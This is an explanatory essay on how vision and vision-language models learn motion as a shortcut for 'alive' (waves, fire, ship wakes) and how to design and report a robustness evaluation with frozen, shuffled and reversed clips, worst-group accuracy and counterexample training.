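The existing detectors did worse on ships without a clear wake, gave lower confidence scores when the wake was weaker, and sometimes reported ships where there was only wake-like water. Together, these results are good evidence that the detectors used the wake, a sign of movement, as a shortcut. HullWake's training penalised changes in its predictions when the wake was weaker, so part of its advantage on that measure is by design. The counts of false detections can't be converted to rates, because the study does not report how many wake-like patches the detectors were tested on.

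The shortcut here links movement to ships rather than to people or animals. A detector trained on swimmers could similarly learn to rely on splashes, and might then falsely detect people in breaking waves. Researchers could test this by weakening the splashes around swimmers to see whether detection drops, and by counting false detections on foam.

People who search the sea by eye may have a similar difficulty. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) for Surveying Marine Fauna* suggests that rough seas make dugongs harder to spot from an aircraft partly because moving white-caps draw observers' eyes. Still photographs largely remove that distraction. They would do the same for a detector, but it could still mistake foam for a swimmer if the two looked alike.

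## How can the shortcut be tested, and what should a robustness evaluation report?

No published study appears to compare a current model's errors on moving non-living things, such as waves and fire, with its errors on still ones. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* comes closest. It tested eight models on predicting what animate and inanimate actors in short videos would do next, but the actors were icons, such as a dog or a ball, that the models could recognise by appearance. A direct test would be fairly easy to build because most of its parts already exist in studies of other errors.

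### Filling the four cells

The test needs clips for each combination of life and movement: moving animals, still plants, moving non-living things and still non-living things. These groups also differ in other ways. Surf is natural and outdoors, for example, while chairs are manufactured and usually indoors. If a model called surf alive more often than chairs, any of these differences could be the reason, rather than movement.

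The best match for a moving thing is the same thing at rest. A tester could film the same bay on a rough day and a calm day, or the same flag in the wind and hanging limp. Fire is harder to match because an unlit fire has no flames, so it differs in appearance as well as movement. Adding manufactured things that move, such as lorries and electric fans, and natural things that don't, such as bare rock and sand, would let naturalness and movement vary separately. Sleeping animals would be a useful addition to the plants, because a model that misses a fern but finds a sleeping cat is probably relying on what animals look like rather than on movement.

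Matching by hand has limits, but the genetic algorithm that Jozwik and colleagues used could pick clips from a larger pool so that ratings for movement, naturalness and likeness to an animal are nearly unrelated to one another. Visual anagrams control appearance even more tightly, but only in still images.

Someone also has to watch every clip at full size to check for animals that the labels missed. If a clip labeled as empty shows a gull behind a breaker, a model that reports an animal is right but would be scored as raising a false alarm. Human annotators have missed many real animals in camera-trap pictures.

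### Four versions of each clip

Showing the model several versions of the same clip separates motion from appearance.

| Version | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Played | everything | nothing |
| Frozen (one frame repeated for the full length) | appearance, implied motion, number of frames | all change |
| Shuffled | every frame | the order, and with it smooth movement |
| Reversed | every frame, smooth movement, speed | the usual direction of events |

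The comparison between played and frozen clips matters most. If a model labels waves "alive" as often in frozen clips as in played ones, real motion is not the cause of the label. The tester should freeze several frames from each clip, since a crest may look more like an animal than a trough does.

A model may score equally on the played and frozen clips because it doesn't detect the motion at all, rather than because it detects the motion and correctly ignores it. Upadhyay and colleagues found this kind of failure with videos that people could easily interpret. The test therefore needs a check, such as asking the model whether anything in the video is moving. A model that can't tell the played clips from the frozen ones may start making the wave error once training teaches it to use motion.

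A frozen image of a breaking wave also still implies motion. To find out whether this affects the results, the tester can compare frozen frames of the rough bay with frozen frames of the calm one, although differences in foam could also affect the comparison.

If the played clips produce more false alarms than the frozen ones, shuffling and reversing the frames can help explain why. If the model reacts to any change between frames, shuffled clips should produce at least as many false alarms as played ones, because neighbouring frames differ more. If it reacts to smooth movement, shuffling should reduce false alarms. Reversal keeps the movement smooth but makes waves roll out to sea and flames sink. If that changes the answers, the model is responding to how the thing moves, not just to whether it moves. *PixFoundation 2.0* (2025) draws a similar distinction for models that locate objects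 in video, separating the question of whether they use real motion or static frames from whether they understand the order of the motion.

Most models receive only a sample of a clip's frames, so the tester should sample the frames before shuffling them. Otherwise the shuffled clip may contain different frames from the original, and a change in the answer could come from those frames rather than from the new order.

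### Blank images and reworded questions

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders found that some models report a person in a plain patch of colour, so the test needs blank and scrambled clips. If a model reports life in blank clips as often as in clips of surf, its answers about surf are not evidence of a shortcut.

It also needs at least two wordings of the question. One could ask whether the video shows a living thing, and the other whether it shows only non-living things. Chen and colleagues used such pairs in *MoHallBench* to catch models that always say yes, and also measured how consistent the answers were:

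consistency = share of cases in which the model gives opposite answers to the two opposite questions

On questions about how a dive or throw ended, MiniCPM-V 4.5 was consistent only 9.1% of the time, so its accuracy figures mean little. InternVL3 was consistent 94.5% of the time but right about missing endings only 5.6% of the time. A habit of saying yes did not cause InternVL3's errors.

An open question, such as "What is in this video?", avoids suggesting an answer. If the model reports something alive, the evaluator should ask what it is and where it is, to distinguish reporting swimmers who aren't there from mistaking the water itself for an animal.

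If the test uses multiple choice, every clip needs a correct option. The wrong options should be equally plausible in all four cells, because they can greatly affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 40.9% when they asked about an absent action very close in meaning to the real one, and 83.7% when the absent action was more distantly related.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 100 clips in each cell and gets these results:

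| Clips (invented example) | Correct | Called alive |
|---|---|---|
| Moving animals | 98% | 98% |
| Plants | 90% | 90% |
| Waves and fire | 86% | 14% |
| Still artefacts | 98% | 2% |

The mean accuracy is 93%, which looks good. But the false-alarm rate is 14% for waves and fire and 2% for still artefacts, a gap of 12 percentage points. With false-alarm rates p and q, each measured on n clips, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

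margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

With rates of 0.14 and 0.02 and 100 clips per cell, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true gap is probably between 5 and 19 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 600 clips per cell.

The formula assumes that the clips are independent. A hundred clips cut from three films of the same beach contain much less information than a hundred clips of different beaches, so the real margin would be wider.

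The two least accurate cells are the ones where life and movement disagree, which is the pattern the movement rule would produce. But when the tester freezes the clips, the model still calls 13% of the waves and fires alive. If the rate for artefacts stays at 2%, the gap is 11 points without any motion, so appearance explains about 11 of the 12 points and motion explains about one.

The uncertainty in that one-point difference depends on how many answers changed. If only one clip changed, from "alive" to "not alive" when frozen, the margin of error is about 2 points. If five clips changed in that direction and four in the other, the difference is still one point, but the margin of error is about 6 points. An evaluation should report the number of changes in each direction, because readers can't work them out from the two rates alone.

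Chen, Soydaner and Saunders drew 2,000 random samples from their images, keeping all the versions of an image together, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. The same method works for clips. If several clips come from one beach, the tester should keep them together.

"Appearance" still covers several explanations. The foam may resemble fur, the frozen wave may imply motion, or the model may treat natural things in general as alive. The extra clips of rock and sand test the last explanation. If the model also called 12% of those alive, the problem would be naturalness rather than anything specific to waves and fire.

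### What an average hides

When all four cells are the same size, a serious failure on waves and fire shows up in the mean. Ordinary test sets are not balanced like this. Suppose waves and fire make up 2% of a test set, and accuracy on them falls from 86% to 50% in a new version of the model:

fall in overall accuracy = share of the test set × fall in that cell = 0.02 × 36 = 0.7 points

A developer could dismiss a 0.7-point drop as noise, and a one-point improvement on everything else would hide it. On the balanced test, the same failure would lower the mean by 9 points.

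Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem. The tester divides the data into groups, calculates the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. In the example, worst-group accuracy is 86% before the change and 50% after, however rare waves and fire are in the test set.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured it for 194 public models that match pictures to text, as CLIP does. In one of their tests, CelebA, models classify photographs of celebrities by whether the person has blonde hair. Few of the men do, so a model might use gender as a clue. In the other, UrbanCars, models classify cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as pickup trucks. Its makers pasted each car onto an urban or rural background and put another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Two types each of car,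 background and object make eight groups.

ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Two of the models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet but 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups. None of the models had trained on UrbanCars, so the associations behind their errors came from their general training data. Associations between surf and people could arise in the same way.

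Larger models were not reliably better. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, but on the worst UrbanCars group it did better in 12 and worse in 13. Across all 26, the larger model scored an average of 4.2 points lower on that group. These results suggest that developers can't count on size to solve the problem, at least up to 3.6 billion parameters, the largest size tested. They are weaker evidence that size does harm, because the comparisons overlap (they come from only 11 sets of models) and the results varied widely.

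Training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on their worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone, but the two sets of models also appear to differ in design.

Average accuracy can also mislead developers while they are building a model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers chose their models' settings by average accuracy on held-out data. The resulting models relied heavily on the shortcut and did badly on the groups where it failed. Yet they often got every training example in those groups right, because they had memorised the examples. A developer who adds a few clips of empty surf to the training set should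 therefore test the model on clips of other beaches.

### One number is not enough

Worst-group accuracy does not identify the shortcut responsible. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, who created UrbanCars, recommend a separate figure for each one:

gap for a shortcut = accuracy in the groups where only that shortcut misleads − accuracy on data like the training set

A standard network was trained on pictures in which the background and the object beside the car each matched the car 95% of the time. It was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading and 11.2 points lower when only the object was. When both were misleading, it was 69.2 points lower, far more than the sum of the two separate drops. Worst-group accuracy would reflect only the 69.2-point drop.

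Movement and scenery are both possible causes of errors on waves and fire. A tester could film lava with nobody around, where only the movement is misleading, a deckchair on a beach, where only the scenery is, and a campfire at an empty campsite, where both are. If the model fails only on the campfire, separate tests of movement and scenery would miss the problem.

When an evaluation has many small groups, at least one will probably score badly by chance, so it should report the number of clips and the uncertainty interval for every group.

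Existing benchmarks can't replace this test. Li and colleagues also made ImageNet-W, which adds a faint watermark to ordinary ImageNet pictures. They had noticed that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. The added watermark made models more likely to predict "carton" and lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, from 76.1% to 49.4%.

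| Benchmark | What the model has to identify | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background |
| CelebA | blonde hair or not | gender |
| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background and a nearby object |
| ImageNet-W | the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes | a watermark |
| SpuriVerse | answers to everyday questions | 124 clues, often a prominent or commonly associated object |

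All five use still pictures, so a model can do well on all of them even if it treats motion as a sign of life.

The watermark also shows that ordinary testing can miss an unknown shortcut. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so testing on them showed only that models were unusually bad at recognising cartons. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes more generally that passing a test for a known shortcut does not prove that a model uses the right features.

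### What should count as alive?

The labels need a definition of "alive", and the biological one is the clearest. Under that definition, a film of an empty beach may well contain living things, such as grass on the dunes, and a model that answers yes to "Does this video show anything alive?" would then be right. So the question should refer to a particular thing, for example by drawing a box around the breaking wave and asking whether what is in the box is alive.

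It would help to label each clip separately for whether the thing is alive, whether it is an animal or person, and whether it acts from its own goals. Jozwik and colleagues' raters agreed most about whether something looked like an animal and least about whether it had agency. They agreed less about whether it was "animate" than about every narrower property except agency, so "animate" is a poor word to use in a question.

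Even the narrower labels can be ambiguous. A picture of a human shadow divided the raters most, perhaps because some rated the shadow and others the person casting it. Raters also disagreed about whether a picture of a human looked like an animal, since not everyone counts people as animals. A test that counts only "animal" answers could miss false reports of people, so it should count "person" answers too.

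The most important label depends on the use. A drone that searches for swimmers has to recognise people, and a wildlife camera has to recognise animals. Neither has to classify seaweed as living, although mistakes about plants still help show which rule a model follows. The question put to the model should define the category, because rewording a category can change the answers completely.

### Why human answers should not set the standard

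People sometimes hesitate over whether an ocean is alive, especially when they have to answer quickly. A model that made the same mistakes would match people's rushed answers but would still be wrong. Biology determines whether something is alive, so an evaluation can take its correct answers from biology instead of polling people.

Other tests need human judgement. Only people can say whether an electrical socket looks like an animal's face. In the Woodward task, where people predict an actor's next move, the "correct" answer is what most people expect, and a quarter of adults chose the other answer for animate actors. In the original experiments, infants' responses to inanimate actors were close to chance. A model that gives the minority answer in this task departs from a common expectation but doesn't make a factual error, as it would by calling surf an animal.

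Human answers are still useful for checking that the clips are clear enough. People should see the same frames as the model, at the same size and without a time limit. If they can't tell distant smoke from a flock of starlings, the clip is too unclear to reveal a shortcut. If they are right 99% of the time and the model 86%, poor picture quality does not explain the difference.

### Do counterexamples remove the shortcut or replace it?

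One possible remedy is to train the model on cases where the shortcut fails, such as empty surf, unattended fires and sleeping animals. Such training can have large effects, as when AlexNet learned to group animal-shaped objects with animals. Afterwards, the model may recognise living things better, or it may have learned a different shortcut.

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes training a network on pictures with small, realistic changes designed to change a classifier's answer. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by 12% over standard training.

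To test whether the benefit extends to new shortcuts, Yang and colleagues, who made SpuriVerse, trained two vision-language models on some kinds of misleading association and tested them on others. The "mixed" training below combined synthetic pictures containing misleading clues with ordinary questions.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: new shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B: new shortcuts | Llama-3.2-11B: ordinary questions |
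|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Misleading pictures only | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Mixed | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The gains on new shortcuts matter because nobody can list every shortcut in advance. Instructions alone helped much less. Warning GPT-4o that a picture might contain misleading clues raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about chance level.

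However, training on misleading pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points for one model and almost 17 for the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the models' original accuracy on these questions came from shortcuts. Alternatively, the models could have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because it is always wrong in the misleading pictures. That rule would work on new shortcuts and fail on ordinary questions, which is the pattern in the table. The equivalent for waves would be a model that learns "if it moves, it is not alive". Testers could detect this by checking the model's accuracy on moving animals, including swimmers in surf.

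Li and colleagues found clearer evidence that one shortcut can replace another. They tested several training methods with labels for only one of the two shortcuts in UrbanCars. One method, group DRO, concentrates training on the groups where the model does worst. With labels only for the background, it reduced the background gap from 14.6 points to 4.2 but increased the gap for the nearby object from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for both shortcuts, it reduced both gaps.

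*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple model. Each clue has a strength, and the classifier is correct if the clues pointing to the right answer have a greater total strength than those pointing to the wrong one. Training on enough counterexamples to a shortcut reduces its strength to zero.

Suppose a thing's real features have a strength of 10, its movement has a strength of 15 and its scenery has a strength of 8. A deckchair's lack of movement counts towards the right answer.

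| Clip (invented example) | Before | After scenery counterexamples | After movement counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, nobody around | 10 + 8 − 15 = 3 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Campfire, empty campsite | 10 − 8 − 15 = −13 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Deckchair on a beach | 10 + 15 − 8 = 17 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

At first the classifier gets only the campfire wrong. After training on scenery counterexamples, it also gets the lava wrong. Its reliance on movement has not grown, but scenery no longer offsets the misleading movement. After training on movement counterexamples, it gets all three right, because scenery alone is too weak to outweigh the real features.

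In this model, the lowest score in the table can only rise as training covers more shortcuts, even while some groups get worse. Alavi found the same pattern with photographs of birds that had two misleading clues, the background and a watermark. Training against the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training against both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group, because worst-group accuracy alone would not show the drop on the watermark photographs.

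Yang and colleagues' models improved on shortcuts outside their training, but Alavi's did not. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs, and training against four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The results might differ because Alavi trained a small network from scratch, while Yang and colleagues started with large pretrained models and trained them on a much wider range of shortcuts. Yang and colleagues' models may also have learned to avoid obvious answers, in which case their improvement is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it seems.

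Bad counterexamples can undo much of the benefit. When 5% of the altered bird pictures had the wrong bird for their label, and training covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A few distant swimmers in a set of "empty surf" clips might cause similar trouble. Software edits can also fail to make the intended change. Alavi used an image generator to change backgrounds automatically, and only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. Real footage is probably better for waves because it is easy to get, and the MOBDrone collection already includes many images of empty sea.

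An alternative is to remove the association from a trained model. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such a method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the MM-SpuBench benchmark from 73.8% to 88.7%, and the older LLaVA-1.6-7B's from 59.7% to 78.3%. But MM-SpuBench asks models to select the feature that best identifies an object, and Yang and colleagues point out that the feature a model selects may not be the one it uses. After unlearning, a model could correctly select an animal's shape over its movement and still classify flames as alive.

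To check whether a model generalizes from counterexamples, a developer could train it on waves and test it on fire, smoke and flags, using the full set of played, frozen, shuffled and reversed clips. If false alarms fall only for waves, the model has probably learned what waves look like. If they fall for all moving non-living things but the model starts missing swimmers, it has replaced one shortcut with another.
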